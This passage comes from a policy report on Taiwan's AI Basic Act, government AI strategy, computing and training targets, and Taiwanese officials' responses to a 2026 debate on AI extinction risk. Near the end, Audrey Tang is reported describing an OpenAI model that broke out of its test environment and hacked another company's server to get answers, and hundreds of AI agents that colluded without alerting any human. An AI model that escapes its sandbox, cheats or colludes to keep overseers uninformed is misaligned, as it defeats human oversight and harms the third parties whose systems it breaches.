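The Taiwan Association for Human Rights criticized the 2024 draft as a castle in the air. Its most specific objection was to Article 5, which required the government to interpret other laws so that they did not hinder new technology. The association feared this would place the act above the Personal Data Protection Act and the rules on finance and medical devices, removing the legal tools that already restrained AI.

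Such a clause appeared in the bill from Ko Ju-chun and his colleagues but not in the cabinet's bill. It led to Article 11 of the act, which is stronger than the sentence the association had objected to. Where laws conflict, the government must now give "priority" to promoting new technologies and services, provided that it respects the seven principles.

Chang does not think Article 11 overrides copyright law. Taiwan's rules on legislation give a specific law precedence over a general one, and he regards the AI Basic Act as general and copyright law as specific. He considers whether the National Central Library, which must by law hold the country's master's and doctoral theses and let visitors read them, could rely on Article 11 to train a language model on theses whose authors had refused publication. He concludes that it could not, because doing so would violate the act's own principles.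 The same reasoning should keep the act from overriding the law on personal data. But this is a scholar's reading of a clause he calls full of doubtful points, and an agency that wanted to use the data could argue for a different one.

The association also said that the draft lacked any concrete path for governing AI, and gave three examples of AI use in government. Taiwan's judicial authorities had planned to draft criminal rulings with generative AI, the justice ministry used an opaque system to predict reoffending, and the health insurance agency was working with Google on a tool to assess the risk of diabetes. Article 19 of the act only partly meets the complaint, because it requires agencies to assess the risks when they use AI and to set internal rules, but not to publish the assessments or let an outsider check them. MODA released broader impact assessments in three areas with the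 NSTC and the education and health ministries on 22 March 2026, as resolutions passed with the act had required, according to MODA's *AI Impact Assessment*.

The Judicial Reform Foundation compared the draft to "a train that only accelerates without any deceleration system". It wanted a list of banned uses like the one in the EU's AI Act, which prohibits social scoring and some kinds of predictive policing, but Taiwan's final act contains no such list.

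The government's defence is that a basic act should state principles and leave detailed rules to the regulators who know each field. Taiwan News reported that Isabel Hou, deputy digital minister, defended the cabinet's bill by saying regulators could fit their rules to particular technologies and uses, and so protect rights without slowing innovation. The argument is reasonable, because the risks of a diagnostic tool have little in common with those of a loan decision, and the health ministry knows more about diagnostic tools than the NSTC does. But it depends on the regulators writing the rules.

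It is also the best answer to doubts about the NSTC's capacity. Chuang and Kuo asked how the council would handle the heavy responsibility of governing AI, and whether it or MODA should manage the detailed regulations. An agency that mostly funds research has little experience of policing companies. Article 2 doesn't require the council to do so, but the council must advise every other regulator on what the act means, which takes lawyers as well as scientists. If a regulator does nothing, the council can press it, but the act doesn't empower the council to write the missing rule itself.

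The two-year deadline is the main safeguard against that. The foundation pointed out that Taiwan's basic laws on communications, the oceans and indigenous peoples all set time limits for revising other laws, while the NSTC's draft set none. Article 18 now gives the government until January 2028 to make, amend or repeal whatever the act requires, though the act attaches no consequence to missing that date. Su Chen-kang, an NSTC deputy minister, said in September 2026 that the government would use the two years to set up risk management and data governance for AI across industries, according to *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢* (謝, 2026).

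## Wu Cheng-wen on sovereign AI, industry and the risks of AI

Once the AI Basic Act was in force, Wu Cheng-wen's council had to draft the national AI development guidelines, a plan for the whole government that a committee chaired by Premier Cho Jung-tai will review. Wu has more control over research grants, public computers and the training of researchers than over the guidelines. He wants Taiwan, already strong in chips, to sell AI systems and services as well. He has spoken about AI mainly as an opportunity, but in September 2026, during an international argument about whether AI could wipe out humanity, he invoked one of the act's principles.

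### The premier's committee

On 21 May 2026 Cho told the cabinet that he would set up and chair the National AI Strategy Special Committee, which will coordinate and oversee AI policy across the government. The NSTC would lead the drafting of the guidelines and submit them to the committee, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). At the same meeting, Cho asked the education ministry to improve teachers' training and assess the risks of AI in schools. He also asked MODA and the government's personnel agency to set out the AI skills civil servants need, the Taipei Times reported.

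The committee first met on 23 June, with business people, academics and local government leaders present. Cho asked the members to help produce guidelines, SETN reported. The government does not appear to have adopted the guidelines by early December, and Cho's speech is the best indication of what they will contain. He named sovereign AI as the strategic goal, told the members to apply the act's seven principles, and said that AI policy had to draw on local industries as well as the central government.

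Ministries have until January 2028 to write AI rules for their own fields. The longer they wait for the guidelines, the more of those rules they will write without a common plan. Cho set dates for the rules and for agencies' risk assessments, but press reports of his instructions include no date for the guidelines.

Wu Cheng-wen also oversees the cabinet's coordination meetings on digital law, together with two other ministers without portfolio, Lin Ming-hsin and Yeh Chun-hsien.

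### What sovereign AI means

At its June meeting, the committee adopted a vision of sovereign AI based on local data and the values of freedom and democracy. CNA reported that the aim was a safe, trustworthy and responsible "ecosystem". Cho wanted Taiwan, whose factories support other countries' inventions, to become a model of how to use AI well.

On sovereign AI, Wu Cheng-wen told a council meeting that Taiwan needed its own data centres and computing infrastructure and should store data locally for security, according to Taiwan News. One of his deputies, Lin Faa-jeng, went further in January 2025. He defined AI sovereignty as a country's full autonomy over AI technology and infrastructure, including its models and data, and said the NSTC wanted to depend less on foreign technology and services, the Taipei Times reported.

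Taiwan is a long way from full autonomy in AI. TAIDE now builds on a model from Google, and American companies design most of the chips that train and run AI. Taiwan also follows American rules on where those chips can be sent. Wu Cheng-wen said in July 2026 that Taiwan would comply with any new US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, according to TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Tech Minister Says AI Robotics Strategy Differs From China*.

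His own version of sovereignty is easier to achieve. A Taiwanese hospital could run a foreign model in a local data centre without sending patients' records abroad. It would still rely on the foreign developer for the next version and have little say over the text used to train the model.

The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing (林宜敬), worries more about that text. "AI believes in what it is trained with," he wrote in *人工智慧對學術界之衝擊* (2026), his slides for a January conference of university presidents. He also proposed, with a question mark, that the United States, Taiwan and the European Union could together make up "Democratic AI". Taiwan would then seek sovereignty through an alliance, contributing chips and relying on friendly countries for much of the rest.

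### Four fields for demonstration

The committee chose education, medicine, finance and justice as the first fields for demonstrating sovereign AI. The most concrete project is in finance, where sixteen financial institutions are working with the government on FinLLM, a language model intended to incorporate Taiwan's financial rules and how its banks assess borrowers. Jan Fang-guan (詹方冠), a deputy minister at the National Development Council, described FinLLM in a speech that 王苡蘋 reported in *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家* (2026).

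Jan said that Taiwan could already use AI to read scans for lung cancer and diabetic eye disease, and that hospitals now needed to share their data. The government plans a common data system for hospitals and an optical network that would move medical images between them almost instantly. Cho's cabinet also has a programme, AI Talent Ark, that trains teachers and encourages them to use AI in lessons and assessing pupils.

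Justice is the most sensitive of the four chosen fields. The judicial authorities' plan to draft criminal rulings with generative AI had already drawn criticism. A mistake in a ruling can take away someone's freedom, and MODA's framework would probably class this use as high-risk. The NSTC can fund work in all four fields but does not regulate any of them.

### Building on chips

On 6 July 2026 Wu Cheng-wen presented a "2035 technology vision". It starts from Taiwan's strength in semiconductors and adds high-performance computing, quantum technology, intelligent robots and sovereign AI, according to CNA's *國科會提2035科技願景 半導體為基礎驅動量子、AI* (2026). His February 2025 slides for university presidents, *科研扎根 × 成果落地*, had already placed a 2035 vision beneath the government's existing programmes on chips, AI, ageing and net-zero emissions.

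Semiconductors are a natural starting point for him. He taught at National Tsing Hua University from 1988 to 2023 and also ran a chip centre at the Industrial Technology Research Institute during those years, according to his official biography. Semiconductors are also where Taiwan is strongest. In *振興科技提升研發效益* (2026), his slides for the January conference, he ranked Taiwan first in the world in contract chipmaking, chip packaging and AI servers, and second to the United States in chip design.

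The slides listed three aims for AI: research on AI systems as a basis for sovereign AI, an industry that sells such systems and services, and a culture of using them. The second aim would correct a weakness that Jan also described, which is that Taiwan's AI industry relies heavily on hardware and has too few applications and high-value services. International rankings place it behind Singapore, South Korea and Japan.

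Wu Cheng-wen also wants to change how his council judges research. Counting papers, patents and licensing income helped Taiwan while it was catching up with richer countries, he argued, but no longer suits a country whose technology industry is close to theirs. Research spending had risen for ten years, but results had improved only a little. He would instead judge research by its effect on industry and society. In medicine, for example, he would ask whether regulators had approved a device or drug and how widely people used it.

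Applied AI should do well under that test, but work with no obvious customer might not, including basic research that takes decades to find a use. He has given basic science some protection. In his 2025 slides, he promised researchers freedom to explore and showed a basic research budget of NT$40.8 billion, 45 per cent more than five years earlier.

Most of the new money for AI is in a programme that the NSTC does not control alone. In 2026 the cabinet approved the AI New Ten Major Construction Projects, whose name recalls the infrastructure programme that industrialized Taiwan in the 1970s. Cho said it would cost more than NT$130 billion over four years, or about NT$32.5 billion a year. It pays for computing, sovereign AI, applications and training. CNA reported that the 2027 science budget, which the NSTC's council meeting agreed in July, puts more money into the programme and into five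 "trusted industries": semiconductors, AI, military technology, security equipment and next-generation communications.

In its September 2024 plan for those five industries, the government set a target for digital businesses, including AI, software and cybersecurity, to produce more than NT$1 trillion in 2026, according to the Control Yuan (監察院).

Wu Cheng-wen has presented the strategy as an offer to other countries, telling the Brazilian magazine Veja, "We want to share knowledge" (Neves, 2026, *‘Queremos compartilhar conhecimento’, diz ministro de Ciência e Tecnologia de Taiwan*). In 2025 the NSTC was also promoting the IC Taiwan Grand Challenge, a competition that had brought start-ups from Britain, the United States and France to Taiwan.

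Taiwan's dependence on a few foreign customers became more visible on 12 November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips go into most AI servers. Four days later, Wu Cheng-wen said that Taiwan should spread its risks and prepare to serve lower-priced markets, according to 台灣大紀元. If Nvidia or its customers cut spending, Taiwanese factories that make expensive servers would be among the first to lose orders. Cheaper products would attract more customers, but margins would probably be lower, and Chinese manufacturers compete hard on price.

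### Computing capacity

The NSTC has more direct responsibility for public computers. In January 2025 it said it would raise the combined speed of the country's supercomputers to 480 petaflops by 2029. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. In June 2026 Jan gave a slightly different target of raising the public sector's total from 124 petaflops to 449 by 2028. He said Taiwan's public and private total was 208.6 petaflops in 2025, which ranked 13th in the world.

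Petaflops are an awkward measure because a chip performs many more calculations a second when each one needs less precision. The NSTC has also described its plans by power use. In 2025 黃皓宸 of 鉅亨網 reported that core AI computing under its chip programme would use 5.1 megawatts by the end of that year and 23 megawatts in 2029. A modern AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws one to two kilowatts, so 23 megawatts would run roughly 11,500 to 23,000 chips. South Korea has announced purchases of 260,000, as Jan pointed out, though most are for private companies.

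Taiwan's public computers will therefore not match the computing power of the largest AI developers, and are more useful to people who cannot buy their own. Wu Cheng-wen has promoted TAIWAN AI RAP, a platform that combines computing power with generative models and tools for adapting them. A small machine-tool company could use it to tune a model on its repair manuals without buying a server. Wu has also urged large companies to share with smaller ones what they have learned from using AI, and said the NSTC would work with the economics ministry on subsidies.

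The government wants half of manufacturers to use AI by 2028, up from about a fifth. The target doesn't measure how much each manufacturer uses it, so a factory with one chatbot might count the same as one that has automated its inspections.

Lin Yi-jing sees a smaller role for public money. He said on 22 September 2026 that the government did not need to lead the AI industry with large budgets and should create the right conditions for private companies, 台灣大紀元 reported. The two positions are compatible as long as public computers mainly serve universities and small firms, but they would conflict if the NSTC tried to build commercial services that companies could provide themselves.

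### Robots and training places

Wu Cheng-wen's plans for robots follow from his idea that technology should benefit the whole of society. The Taipei Times reported in May 2024 that he described the NSTC's mission in those terms in his first week as minister. In July 2026 he said Taiwan had "a different strategy about developing robotics" from China's and wanted robots to help people rather than to compete with China.

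The government is building its robotics work around two centres in the south, at Shalun and Liujia. They will focus first on restaurants, logistics, medical care and disaster rescue. Jan linked future labour shortages to the country's ageing population and low birth rate, which helps explain the choice. But service robots must move safely among customers and patients, which is harder than repeating one task behind a fence in a factory.

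These systems also need people to build and run them, and the government aims to provide 400,000 AI training places by 2028. The target is measured in 人次, or instances of participation, so a person who takes two courses can count twice. Jan's version of the target also includes people recruited from abroad. The total is therefore a much better measure of how much training the government has arranged than of how many skilled specialists Taiwan has gained.

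On 16 September 2026 Wu Cheng-wen explained which government bodies would train people in AI, as 林 (2026) reported in *投資台灣AI世代，國科會聚焦育才、跨部會拚40萬人次*. The education ministry is responsible for most teaching in schools and universities, and the NSTC helps it train researchers at universities. The economics and labour ministries train people outside schools and universities, and MODA concentrates on software.

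So the council is responsible for only a small part of the 400,000, but its part takes longer and is harder to replace. It also funds a month of intensive robotics training for people with master's degrees or doctorates, with help finding a job afterwards. By comparison, anyone who registers with the economics ministry's online school for small businesses can take free courses on AI for marketing or accounting.

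### Human autonomy and human survival

The argument about human survival began in the United States. In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI might kill everyone before the end of the decade. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the previous week. *AI安全爭議* (2026), by Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, reported that Anthropic's chief executive called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, while President Donald Trump dismissed the crisis as a hoax.

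The next day, Wu Cheng-wen said Taiwan had to ensure "human autonomy" in both developing and using AI, 台灣大紀元 reported. "Human autonomy" is the second of the seven principles in the AI Basic Act. In the text published by Taiwan's Presidential Office, Article 4 requires the government to support human autonomy, respect basic rights and cultural values, and allow human oversight. 台灣大紀元 presented Wu's proposal as a way to reduce AI's risks, which suggests he reasoned that AI is safer if people can supervise it and make the final decision.

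That reasoning works well for many uses of AI inside Taiwan. For example, a bank employee can review a loan application that software has rejected, and a doctor can overrule a software diagnosis. The reasoning is weaker against the danger that Coxon described, because people can only overrule a system if they know what it is doing and can still stop it. In addition, foreign companies develop the most advanced models, and a Taiwanese principle has little influence over those companies.

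台灣大紀元 led its report with the principle, not with a new rule or research fund. The NSTC (國科會) had already offered some relevant research money in May 2025, when it invited proposals for a programme on the next generation of AI and named safety and robustness among its directions. The call noted public concern after OpenAI disbanded its AI ethics team, but it also cited the government's AI action plan and the needs of industry, so safety was one aim among several. Wu Cheng-wen's statement came 16 months later, and there is no sign that fears of extinction prompted the programme.

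Former digital minister Audrey Tang had made a more ambitious proposal the day before. In a Facebook post that Newtalk reported in *AI 滅世在即？ 唐鳳也發聲* (2026), Tang recalled signing a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tang cited an incident from a July column, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another AI company's server to get the answers. Tang wrote that hundreds of AI agents colluded and none tried to alert a human.

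On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's quickly followed. Tang argued that these promises were not enough, because a company that stops voluntarily will fall behind rivals that do not. Tang compared the problem to the hole in the ozone layer, which countries tackled effectively only after the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals. Tang therefore supported international cooperation to set the pace at which AI improves itself.

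In a Japanese television interview on 21 September, which the public archive SayIt published as *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang did not want to slow them all down. Translation and other tools that people know to be safe should keep accelerating, Tang said, but computing power meant for systems beyond anyone's understanding should go to safer uses. Tang also wanted outsiders to be able to verify what AI systems do.

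The two positions are compatible, since Wu Cheng-wen was describing how Taiwan should develop and use AI, while Tang was asking governments to restrain a race among companies, most of them outside Taiwan. But Tang also proposed a way to deal with a developer that ignores good principles, a problem Wu Cheng-wen's statement did not address. In slides from January, Lin Yi-jing had been more pessimistic than either, calling AI "a huge threat to humanity" and saying that nobody could stop its development.

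Taiwan would find it difficult to join the kind of treaty Tang wants. Isabel Hou, the deputy digital minister, told a conference in New York on 29 September that Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations system was a great loss for AI safety, Newtalk reported in *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講* (2026). Taiwan is not a party to the Montreal Protocol but has followed its limits voluntarily, and it could do the same with a treaty on AI.

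Taiwan's cooperation would matter more this time because, according to Hou, it made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips and AI servers. Any international limit on computing power would therefore depend on what its factories sold and to whom. Wu Cheng-wen has already accepted that the United States can restrict where advanced chips go, although the US government's main reason has been national security rather than protecting humanity's survival.
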